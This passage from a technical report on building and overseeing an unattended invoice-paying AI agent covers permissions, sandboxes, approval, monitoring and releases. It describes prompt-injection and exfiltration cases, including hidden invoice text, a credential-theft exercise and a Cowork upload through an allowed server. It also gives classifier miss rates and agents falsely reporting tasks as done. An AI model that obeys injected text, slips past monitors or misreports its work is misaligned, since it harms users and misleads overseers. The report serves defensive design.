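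The subset rule is weak. An agent with all of the manager's access except the salary records would satisfy it and could still redirect payments. Least privilege is stricter, but it requires knowing what access the agent will need. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to determine this when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. It's easier to determine for the invoice agent, which does the same job every night, than for a general office assistant.

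Permission checks also depend on the accuracy of the data they use. In Mouzouni's first evaluation, on eight invented documents, the software that imported files gave them the wrong role labels. A sales agent then received personnel and finance material in most queries, even though every permission check passed. The invoice agent has the same weakness if its rule is "pay only suppliers on file" and somebody has added a fraudulent supplier to the file.

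### Written instructions and enforced rules

The company could write "never change bank details" in the prompt. The model would usually comply, but it might not if a summary omitted the sentence or someone emailed a persuasive argument for an exception. Soldani distinguishes these advisory instructions from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which software enforces.

Permission rules usually allow an action, deny it or ask a person. The harness compares each tool call with them before running it:

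```
deny    change_bank_details
deny    pay_invoice    if tonight's total would pass $60,000
ask     pay_invoice    if the amount is over $5,000
allow   pay_invoice    if the supplier is on file
allow   read_invoice, read_order
otherwise: deny
```

An $8,000 payment to a known supplier matches both the "ask" rule and the first "allow" rule, so the outcome depends on which the software checks first. If it checks deny rules, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, a person has to approve the payment. If it checks allow rules first, the payment goes through without approval. Checking deny rules first also means that a careless allow rule added later can't override a deny rule.

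Permission rules for general-purpose tools can easily allow more than intended. A rule that allows any Python script allows nearly everything, because a script can delete files or send data across the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands, and many of those rules were this broad. The invoice agent needs a much narrower tool. If `pay_invoice` accepts only an invoice number and looks up the bank account itself, the model cannot supply an account number. The payment service should enforce the limits too, in case a bug lets a call bypass the harness.

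### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose invoice 23 contains a line of white text on a white background with an instruction to send the payment to a different account. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model may follow the hidden instruction because it receives the company's instructions and the invoice's contents as text in the same context.

It is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to send its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

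An ordinary access check doesn't catch this, because the request comes from a program with permission to make it. It is also hard to tell which part of a language model's context led to a tool call. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origin of prompts and data so that access rules can take it into account. Until that works reliably, the safest remedy is to withhold permissions that a fraudster could exploit, such as permission to change bank details.

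Some models resist injection far better than others. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each on models current in July 2026. According to Anthropic, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access, and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% without such a safeguard, and no attack succeeded with one. The choice of model made much more difference here than the reviewer did, which counts against the view that infrastructure matters more. However, Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results appeared.

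A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying, as a fraudster can by sending a new invoice every week to an agent that reads them all. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a different test, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, but 5–6% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

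The model's resistance also fails when the harmful instruction comes from its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 repetitions, Claude completed the theft 24 times. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the theft.

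An injection can also outlast the run it arrived in. If the invoice agent saves "supplier 117 has a new account number" in its notes, it will read the false statement again every night. Stored state therefore needs protection from what the agent reads as well as from crashes.

### Tokens and sandboxes

Services commonly accept a token, a string that stands in for a password and can carry limits on what its holder may do. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens. For the invoice agent, the process could work like this:

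1. At 02:00, software outside the sandbox proves the agent's identity to the company's authorization server.
2. The server issues a token that names the agent, the manager it acts for, the operations it may perform, and an expiry time of 03:00.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the token. The agent asks the proxy to pay invoice 23.
4. The proxy checks the request against the rules, attaches the token and forwards it to the payment service.
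5. The payment service checks the token and its own limits before it pays.

If a proxy holds an agent's access token, the agent can use the token without being able to read or leak it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement for coding agents that run in the cloud. Code in the sandbox holds only a narrow credential for the proxy. Before adding the real token, the proxy checks, for instance, that the agent is sending changes to the right branch of a repository.

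Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it doesn't restrain a hijacked agent while the token is still valid. It can also interrupt legitimate work. If tokens last an hour, a longer run needs a new one, and the run stops if only a manager's login can provide it. An agent with its own identity can request a new token without anyone logging in.

A sandbox needs to restrict access to both files and the network. If it restricts only file access, a hijacked agent could send out anything it can read. If it restricts only network access, the agent could disable those restrictions by altering files outside its workspace.

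Even a sandbox that does both can leak data through a permitted address. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher placed a file in a user's workspace containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. It now treats approving an address as allowing everything that someone can do there. Approving the bank's address for the invoice agent might also let the agent add payees.

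Anthropic adds that the standard isolation tools held up in these incidents, while the filter it had written itself failed. This is a reason for a small team to use existing isolation tools rather than build its own.

Even a sandbox with no leaks doesn't limit what the agent does through connected apps, according to Anthropic's help page for Cowork. The agent therefore still needs narrow permissions.

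### What human approval catches

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running any command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts.

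In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

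Anthropic also reports that people caught only 6 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a human to the automatic reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an accountant approving real payments. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells auto mode as part of its product. But the decline over a session is what one would expect when people approve many commands in a row.

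People also turn approval off more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. If so, users can't oversee an agent this way when it runs while they are asleep.

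Auto mode first applies the permission rules, then sends most of the remaining riskier actions to a classifier, which is a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the results of tools, which might contain an injection. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured these error rates:

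| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Unauthorized risky actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

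Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher rate from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios. Many got through as file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. The two figures are hard to compare because the outside testers deliberately chose cases in which the user's permission was unclear.

The invoice company can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance what it consents to. Ordinary code can check whether $4,200 is under the limit and whether the supplier is on file. Determining whether the invoice matches the order still takes judgement, but that is the agent's main task anyway.

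### Approval at 02:00

If a rule requires approval and nobody is available to give it, the software can refuse the action, stop the run or save the request for later. When Claude Code runs unattended in auto mode, the agent receives a refusal for each blocked action and can look for a safer alternative. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the software ends the run.

If the classifier's 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks applied to each of the invoice agent's 200 steps, about 55% of nights would include at least one wrongful block. Most would require only a retry. But if the classifier kept blocking the same legitimate payment, the run would end and the remaining suppliers would have to wait for their payments.

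Saving the request works better for invoices. The agent sets the $8,000 invoice aside, continues with the rest, and leaves the manager a list for the morning. The approval should name the exact supplier, account and amount, so that none of these can change after the manager agrees. It should also expire and work only once, since Zheng and colleagues showed that restoring an old checkpoint can bring back a used approval.

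The list needs to be short, because a manager will probably give more thought to three unusual payments than to 40 routine ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may look harder at plans, or plans may need more correction.

A common recommendation is to require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface were irreversible, so this rule would rarely interrupt most agents. Claude classified the individual tool calls behind that estimate, and about half were in software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. One in five of the invoice agent's steps is a payment, so requiring approval for every payment would interrupt it often. The company has to choose which payments need approval, for instance by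 amount or by whether it has paid the supplier before.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. If a manager approves payments by replying to an email and the agent can send email from the manager's account, the approval is worthless. Mouzouni argues that high-risk approvals need a channel that is outside the agent's environment, that the agent can't read or write to, and that requires separate proof of identity, such as a fingerprint on a phone. Mouzouni checked the public documentation of agent platforms from Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Google and found that none enforced all three conditions. Amazon came closest on a related point because its access rules run outside the agent's code, but they can only allow or deny an action.

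### Standards and disclosure

Companies already have standards for giving software an identity and limited access, and standards work in 2026 is mostly an attempt to apply them to agents. Booth and colleagues consider OAuth for granting access and OpenID Connect for showing who has logged in and what they have consented to. Other candidates are standards for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs and for creating and removing accounts across systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, already uses OAuth as its main method of authorization.

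A token can show that the invoice agent is allowed to pay suppliers, but not that the manager wanted it to pay invoice 23. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent could convey the intent behind an action, how to bind its actions to a human authorization, and whether its identity should be permanent or last only for one task. They limit the proposed project to agents inside organizations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The project therefore doesn't cover a supplier's agent that contacts the invoice agent to dispute a payment.

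Progress has been slow. The February paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of those comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting feedback to inform a draft project description. The centre's planned practical guide would come after that. Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from attackers. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles specifically for agents.

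Companies that buy an agent often can't find out how its maker handles permissions, identity and isolation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, covering 45 facts about each, including approval requirements, sandboxing and emergency stops. No public information was found for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 17% of all entries. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model. Most did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI, so a supplier might not know that a query came from an agent.

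Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and a product with a missing entry may as easily have a good safeguard as a bad one. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. A company in the invoice firm's position would have to ask the vendor, or test the agent with a dummy bank account to see what it can access.

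## Monitoring and deployment

Suppose the invoice agent is supposed to pay Hartley Supplies $1,300 but pays Hartley Services instead. Both suppliers are on file and the amount is under the limit, so no permission rule stops the payment. The bank accepts it, the run ends normally, and nobody notices until Hartley Supplies asks for its money. An engineer then has to find out what the agent did at 02:19 one night last week.

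### One run as a trace

A trace is made up of spans. *A²E* (2026), which describes an auditing system for agents, defines a span as an operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. Spans nest, so the top one covers the whole run and those below it cover smaller and smaller parts. The spans for invoice 31 might look like this:

```
invoke_agent invoice-agent               25 min  ok
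  ... (invoices 1 to 30)
  invoice 31                               38 s  ok
    chat                                    5 s  ok
    execute_tool read_invoice 31            1 s  ok  Hartley Supplies, $1,300
    chat                                    6 s  ok
    execute_tool find_supplier "Hartley"    1 s  ok  88, Hartley Services
    chat                                    7 s  ok
    execute_tool find_orders 88             2 s  ok  order 5518, $1,300
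    chat                                    8 s  ok
    execute_tool match_invoice 31, 5518     2 s  ok  saved
    chat                                    4 s  ok
    execute_tool pay_invoice 31             2 s  ok  bank accepted
  ... (invoices 32 to 40)
```

Each `chat` span records one model call, with the model's name, the number of tokens and, if the company allows it, the input and output text. Each `execute_tool` span records the tool's name and any error, and can also include the arguments and the result.

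The engineer starts at the payment and reads the trace upwards. The tool paid supplier 88 because the agent had matched the invoice to one of supplier 88's orders. The order search returned a correct result for supplier 88. The mistake happened in the supplier search, where the model typed "Hartley" instead of the full name and the tool returned one supplier with no indication that there were two. A more careful model or a better search tool would have prevented it, so the trace shows where the mistake happened but not whether the model or the infrastructure was to blame.

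This was an easy case because cause and effect were a few lines apart. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an out-of-date memory at step 3 and fails because of it at step 18. It says standard spans don't capture how fresh a memory is or where a piece of reasoning came from. If the agent had taken "Hartley is supplier 88" from its own notes, the engineer would also need the trace of the run that wrote the note. Work that passes between agents causes a similar problem. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached.

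Software that automatically finds the faulty step in an agent's run is less impressive than its published accuracy suggests. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried a rule that always blames the last step without reading the run. For invoice 31, it would have blamed the payment. The rule was right in 67% to 96% of cases, depending on the data, but it did little better than chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step.

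### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The harness, the payment service and the supplier database may come from different makers, and their spans can be combined into one trace only if they share a format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a shared format and naming conventions. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies the names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` used above. The company's developers would add the "Invoice 31" span themselves. The conventions also define fields for the agent's version, the model requested, the model that answered, the token counts and the type of any error.

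In late 2026 these conventions are still unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that holds the model's provider. After a change like that, an alert that searches for the old name finds no matches and doesn't fire. OpenTelemetry therefore asks makers of existing tools to keep using the older names unless a developer opts in to the new ones. In June the project moved the conventions to their own repository. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), that repository had no official release as of 21 August, and in October it was still labeled "Development".

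Adopting the conventions also takes work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that engineers have to find where to attach the recording code in each agent framework, translate the framework's operations into the standard names, test the result, and maintain it as the framework changes. The project says this takes "substantial engineering time" and is testing whether a team of agents can do much of it. This modestly supports the claim that infrastructure takes most of the work, and hints that its share may fall.

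### Runs that succeed and are wrong

Every span in the trace for invoice 31 has the status "ok". Ordinary monitoring tracks error rates, response times, and whether the service is up. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these measure whether a response came, not whether it was right. Of the public AI incidents the paper could verify, 53% were silent failures, which these measures don't detect. The true share could be higher, because a silent failure becomes public only if somebody notices it.

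Agents add a kind of silent failure that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, in which the agent reports that it has finished a task but the database shows that it hasn't. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but no refund exists. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents designed to announce when they are done. Some of that high share comes from the design, since an agent that has to announce completion to stop will usually announce it.

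Silent failures were also a theme of InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a panel of five practitioners on 14 October. InfoQ's summary mentions two gradual causes, semantic drift and embedding drift. In semantic drift, a word or data field changes its meaning but keeps its name. For example, if the purchasing department began to use "closed" for orders that are complete but unpaid, the invoice agent would skip them every night without reporting an error. Embedding drift affects the lists of numbers that many search tools use to compare texts.

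### What can catch them

The most dependable check compares the agent's report with records the agent doesn't control. Each morning, an ordinary program could compare the payments the agent reported with the bank's list. That would reveal a missing or double payment, but not the Hartley mistake, because both records would show the same destination for the money. To catch that, the program would need to check the payment against an independent source, such as the account number printed on the invoice. It would then also flag every supplier that has changed banks, which a manager should review anyway.

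*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) found a similar limit. A check that the agent had completed all its required work caught all seven runs that had quietly stopped early, but monitors that watched the agent's behaviour caught only one of three runs in which it had made something up. The samples are tiny, but the results fit Dubey's conclusion that detecting a plausible but wrong value requires an outside reference. A program can also recompute a total from the tool results the agent received, which takes very little compute, but this check would have passed invoice 31.

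Dubey also used detection to repair runs. Software outside the model returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for a control that only tried again. It raised overall task success from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. The invoice agent could use this method only before it makes a payment.

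Human review catches mistakes that nobody thought to write a check for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of silent failures in one agent system, where the best detector was a person reading the output. But random sampling finds rare errors slowly. If the agent makes one wrong match every five nights and an accountant reviews four of each night's 40 invoices, the accountant will find one wrong match every 50 nights on average. It's better to review the invoices the agent is most likely to match wrongly, such as those without an order number or from a supplier whose name resembles another's.

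An automatic detector can choose which invoices an accountant reviews, but it shouldn't decide which payments to block. At that error rate, five invoices in 1,000 are wrong. A detector that catches 90% of the wrong ones and falsely flags 5% of the others will flag about 54, of which only four or five are really wrong. That is far too inaccurate for blocking payments but quite good for choosing what to review, since the accountant reads 54 invoices instead of 1,000 and still sees nine in ten of the mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif also conclude that such monitors should rank runs for review. On the agent benchmark they used, the model's internal states were a better signal than the length or wording of the transcript, but a company that rents its model usually can't see those states.

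Many teams use a second model as a judge, which reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. A judge could well detect that "Supplies" and "Services" are different words, but if it sees only the transcript, it can't detect that the supplier file itself is wrong. Dubey found that judging every step this way costs more than running the agent. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, judges tended to label tasks "completed" regardless of the actual outcome. The same study found that simple statistical classifiers detected false success nearly as well as fine-tuned neural networks and ran 3,300 times faster than a call to a judge. However, these classifiers need examples of past failures, which a new agent doesn't have.

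Alerts on cost, step count and repeated actions are easy to set up because the trace already contains the numbers. They catch an agent that calls the same tool with the same arguments 30 times, or one that uses three times its normal tokens. The thresholds should apply per invoice, or the alarm will go off at the end of every month when more invoices arrive. Step count should also have a lower limit, since a run that takes two steps per invoice is probably skipping something. Invoice 31 took the usual ten calls and would not have triggered any of these alerts.

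Detecting a run that never started requires an alarm outside the agent's own system. When the agent finishes, it sends a short message to a separate service, which alerts someone if nothing has arrived by 03:15. If the agent sent the message at the start of the run, a crash at 02:05 would go unnoticed. A message that arrives on time can still hide a failure. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a workflow in which every service stays available while one transfer between them silently drops events. An agent that reports "0 invoices, 0 errors" may have received no invoices, or its link to the mailbox may have broken. Comparing its count with the number of emails that arrived shows which happened.

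All these checks are better at preventing repeat failures than new ones. In the eight-week study, thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident but stopped 87% of them from happening again. The first result is partly true by definition, because a problem that a test had stopped in advance would never have become an incident. The 87% is still a good reason to write a new check after each failure.

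### What the records cost and expose

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts a typical agent run at tens to a few hundred spans. The invoice run has 441: ten for each invoice's model and tool calls, one for each invoice as a whole, and one for the run. The spans themselves are small, but the text inside them can take up a lot of space because every model call receives the whole context again. If each of 200 calls adds 200 tokens to the context, at about four bytes per token, the run produces 160 kilobytes of new text. Saving the full input of every call takes about 16 megabytes, a hundred times as much, and doubling the number of steps would quadruple that total. This is trivial for one nightly agent, but a thousand such agents running every hour would fill about 380 gigabytes a day, and monitoring companies commonly charge by volume. Saving each message once and referring back to it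 avoids most of this.

Engineers traditionally save money by keeping every trace that contains an error and a small sample of the rest. This works badly for agents, because the trace for invoice 31 contains no error and would probably be thrown away. It makes more sense to keep the trace of every run that moves money and to delete the bulky text after a few months.

The text is also the most sensitive part. The conventions leave out messages and instructions unless a developer opts in, and they include a warning that messages are likely to contain personal data. But without that text, the engineer investigating invoice 31 would have seen little more than a column of "ok". One compromise is to store supplier and order numbers in the ordinary trace and the full text separately, with access restricted to a few people. This prevents everyone else who can read the monitoring screen from seeing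 invoices that the permission system would have kept from them.

Secrets can end up in the recorded data even when messages are left out. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a program with a password in its launch command. The recording software copied the whole command onto every span and sent it to the bank's monitoring vendor. Kröhling's company sells a tool that finds such leaks, but the mechanism is simple and could affect an agent just as easily. Filters should remove secrets before the data leaves the company.

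### Releasing a new version

To prevent another Hartley mistake, the team changes the search tool to require a tax number and changes the prompt to tell the model where to find one. Either change alone would make things worse, because the old prompt would call the new tool without a tax number. The safest unit to release, and to withdraw, is therefore the whole agent:

```
invoice-agent 2026-12-05.1
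  model        exact dated version
  prompt       revision 41
  tools        find_supplier 5, pay_invoice 7, ...
  permissions  policy 12
  harness      3.8.2
```

If every span carries this version number, the engineer can find out which combination the agent was using when it paid a given invoice. InfoQ's *The Platform Engineering Playbook for Production LLMs* recommends a shared registry of prompt versions for similar reasons, after its author dealt with hallucinations in an inventory system. However, returning to an older version, like returning to an old checkpoint, must not restore permissions the company has since revoked.

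Before release, the team can run the new version on recorded cases, for example 500 past invoices with known correct outcomes and a fake payment tool. The model generates new replies in these tests, whereas in replay after a crash the engine reuses the old ones. The model may search for something no earlier run searched for, so the test needs a working copy of the supplier database rather than a list of recorded answers. InfoQ (2026), in a report on the QCon AI Boston conference, warns that tests of a single exchange miss failures that develop over several turns, so the cases should cover whole runs.

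A perfect score on the 500 recorded invoices doesn't prove that the new version is as accurate as the old one, which gets 0.5% of invoices wrong. A version that gets 0.6% wrong still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Testing on the recorded cases will expose a version that is clearly broken, but probably not one that is slightly worse.

The usual next step is a canary release, in which the new version gets a small share of the real work. If it gets four invoices a night, it handles about 120 in a month. On average, 0.6 of them would be wrong at the old error rate and 1.2 at twice that rate, a difference too small to detect from one month's results. Canary releases suit services with millions of requests a day, but for a small agent they mostly catch crashes and gross errors. They also need a fixed rule for which version handles which invoice, and both versions must build idempotency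 keys the same way. Otherwise, both may pay the same invoice.

A shadow run gives a small team more information. The new version processes all 40 invoices without paying them, and the accountant looks only at those where the old and new versions disagree. This roughly doubles the bill for model calls, and it can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

Rolling back is quick if the old version is still installed, since the trigger only has to start that version instead. It doesn't recover money the new version has already sent. It can also fail if the new version has saved notes in a format the old one can't read, or if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

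Some runs may be unfinished when the version changes, and durable execution may be unable to replay their histories through the new code. The simplest solution is to keep both versions available and let each run finish on the one it started with. The invoice agent runs for 25 minutes a night, so the team can avoid the problem by releasing at noon. An agent that waits a week for somebody's approval needs the old version for at least a week. If the old version has a security hole, the team should instead stop its runs between steps, check with the bank which payments went through, and start new runs from the company's own records.

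### When the provider changes the model

When a company uses a provider's model, that model can change without the company releasing a new version of its software. Software often requests a model by a general name, and the provider decides which exact model to use. The OpenTelemetry conventions have separate fields for the requested name and the model that generated the response, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as example values. It is easy to set up an alert for any change in the second field.

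The new model may be better in general and still break the agent, because the prompt and harness were developed around the old model's behavior. Suppose the old model always called one tool at a time, and the new one calls `match_invoice` and `pay_invoice` together. If the harness runs both at once, the payment may start before the match has been saved. Or suppose the prompt includes the instruction "flag anything unusual", which the old model largely didn't follow. The new one follows it and leaves 25 invoices for the manager every morning. The new model may also write longer replies and reach the spending limit at invoice 33.

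Requesting an exact dated version postpones the change until the provider retires that version, so the team can choose when to switch and can test the new model like any other release. Providers can also alter the software that runs a model without changing the model's name, and no field in the trace would record this. The InfoQ panel called for continuous evaluation of models, and a small version of that is practical here. The team could run 20 of the recorded invoices every evening and hold the 02:00 run if the results have changed.

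## Source-code studies: how much of an agent is infrastructure

The infrastructure around the invoice agent is already larger than its prompt and loop. Several researchers have read the code of working agents, the most direct way to find out whether real systems have similar proportions. Their findings mainly provide evidence about the claim that infrastructure takes most of the work, and much less about task success or failures.

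### Inside Claude Code

Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a compiled program and doesn't publish its source. In late March 2026, it mistakenly included an internal debugging file in a routine update, exposing nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, used the exposed code to follow a request such as "fix the failing test" through the program. At the centre they found much the same loop that Bolin describes for Codex. The surrounding code does the following on each turn:

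- Before every model call, up to five routines shorten the context, starting with the cheapest. The first replaces oversized tool results with references. The last has a model summarize the conversation, and runs only if the other four haven't freed enough space.
- If the reply hits the length limit, the program can retry with a higher limit, up to three times. If the main model fails, it can switch to another.
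- Each tool request passes through as many as seven layers of protection, including deny rules, auto mode's classifier and a sandbox for shell commands. Any one of them can block it.
- Tools that only read can run in parallel, while tools that change something run one at a time.
- The program saves the session in a mostly append-only file. Resuming a session does not bring back permissions the user granted in it, which avoids one of the problems Zheng and colleagues found with restored checkpoints.

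Some of this code has caused security problems. If a shell command contained more than 50 subcommands, Claude Code showed one general approval prompt instead of checking each subcommand against the deny rules, because checking them all froze the interface. Two other vulnerabilities, which Anthropic fixed within weeks, arose because Claude Code ran a project's extensions before asking the user whether to trust the project.

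### Where the 98.4% comes from

The paper's best-known figure is that 1.6% of Claude Code is decision logic and the other 98.4% is infrastructure. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "community analysis" rather than their own measurement. They don't say who did the analysis or how the code was counted, and they place community analysis in the weakest of their three tiers of evidence. Later in the paper they rely on the figure more heavily, writing that the ratio "is not accidental".

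The paper's GitHub page, VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, drops the hedge and opens with the 1.6% as fact. The blogger finisky, in *Claude Code*, also omits the hedge and calls the figure the paper's sharpest number. Greyling's *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI* attributes it to "one community estimate" in the text but not in the title. No published count behind the figure has been found.

A different count shows how much the answer depends on the categories. cookiesheep, in *Claude Code 架构分析*, an unsigned and undated Chinese tutorial, divides the code like this:

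| Part of Claude Code | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities, commands and miscellaneous | about 200,000 | 48% |
| Terminal interface | about 73,000 | 18% |
| Tools | about 51,000 | 12% |
| Infrastructure | about 32,000 | 8% |
| Core harness | about 12,000 | 3% |
| Other | about 49,000 | 11% |

Here infrastructure is 8% of the code, compared with 98.4% in the earlier count. The 8% is surely too low, because Liu and colleagues found much of the permission code in a utilities folder, which this tutorial presumably puts in its largest category. But 98.4% is too high for an agent that runs unattended, because it includes the terminal interface, which the invoice agent wouldn't need to pay suppliers at 02:00.

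The small number depends just as much on which code is counted. The file with the main loop makes up 0.4% of the tutorial's total. The seven files the tutorial lists as central make up about 1.7%, and everything it calls the core harness makes up 3%. The 1.7% is close to the well-known 1.6%, but that may be a coincidence. Those seven files also route tool calls and store sessions, which Liu and colleagues count as infrastructure.

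Some community counts are wrong. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak*, by johnson00111, reports 46,000 lines for one component, QueryEngine. The tutorial reports 1,295 lines for that file, and Liu and colleagues list it at 47 kilobytes, so someone probably mistook bytes for lines.

Even a careful count would be hard to interpret, because the model makes most of Claude Code's decisions and isn't in the code. If the invoice agent has 20,000 lines of infrastructure plus 300 lines of prompts and loop, its decision logic is 1.5% of the total. If the team then trusts the model less and writes 3,000 lines of matching rules, so that the model only reads numbers off the page, decision logic rises to 14% even though the model is doing less. A small share of decision logic can therefore mean that the builders rely heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues describe Claude Code in roughly these terms, and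 contrast it with frameworks such as LangGraph, where the developer lays out the possible steps as a graph.

### What fills the larger agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Ten are coding agents, and the eleventh, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that people use through messaging apps. The codebases range from about 5,000 to 1.1 million lines, though the researchers caution that these counts are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

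They conclude that most of the code in the large agents is for safety, user experience and letting users and other companies add features, and has little to do with completing tasks. About three-fifths of OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, is its terminal, web and desktop clients and a kit for developers. Codex has more than 100,000 lines for things like connections with other programs, plugins and a voice feature.

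Mini-SWE-Agent, a research project, fits the essentials of an agent into about 100 lines of code: a loop, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and limits on steps and cost. Its reported scores on a benchmark of real software bugs are in the same range as those of far larger agents, although the teams used different models at different times. So the finding supports the statement about work but does little to support the one about task success.

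Much of the extra code also assumes that somebody is watching. The table shows two protections that an unattended agent needs, as Barbaste and colleagues found them in seven of the agents:

| Agent | Approximate lines | Sandbox | When the agent gets stuck repeating itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 5,000 | Choice of outside tools | Limits on steps, time and malformed replies |
| Pi | 80,000–110,000 | None by default | No detection, by design |
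| Claude Code | 500,000 | Optional | No detection |
| OpenCode | 578,000 | None | Asks the user after three identical tool calls |
| Gemini CLI | over 600,000 | Built in | Stops after five identical tool calls |
| Hermes | 642,000 | Containers or remote machines; none when run locally | Warns the model; the automatic stop is off by default |
| Codex | 1.1 million | Built in | No detection |

OpenCode's question to the user works when a developer is at the keyboard, but nobody would be there to answer it at 02:00. A company could adopt an agent with half a million lines of code and still have to add basic protections before running it unattended overnight. In an earlier edition, Barbaste and colleagues suspected that the largest agents were also the ones with built-in sandboxes, but the pattern did not hold once Hermes and OpenCode were added to the sample.

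### What recurs and what varies

Two other studies looked at more agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) analysed 13 open-source coding agents on 12 dimensions, which cover how an agent decides what to do next, uses tools, and manages context, state and models. Claude Code was not included because it had no public source repository. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 projects of many kinds as they stood on 23 March 2026, comparing how they delegate to helper agents, manage context, provide tools, enforce safety and coordinate work.

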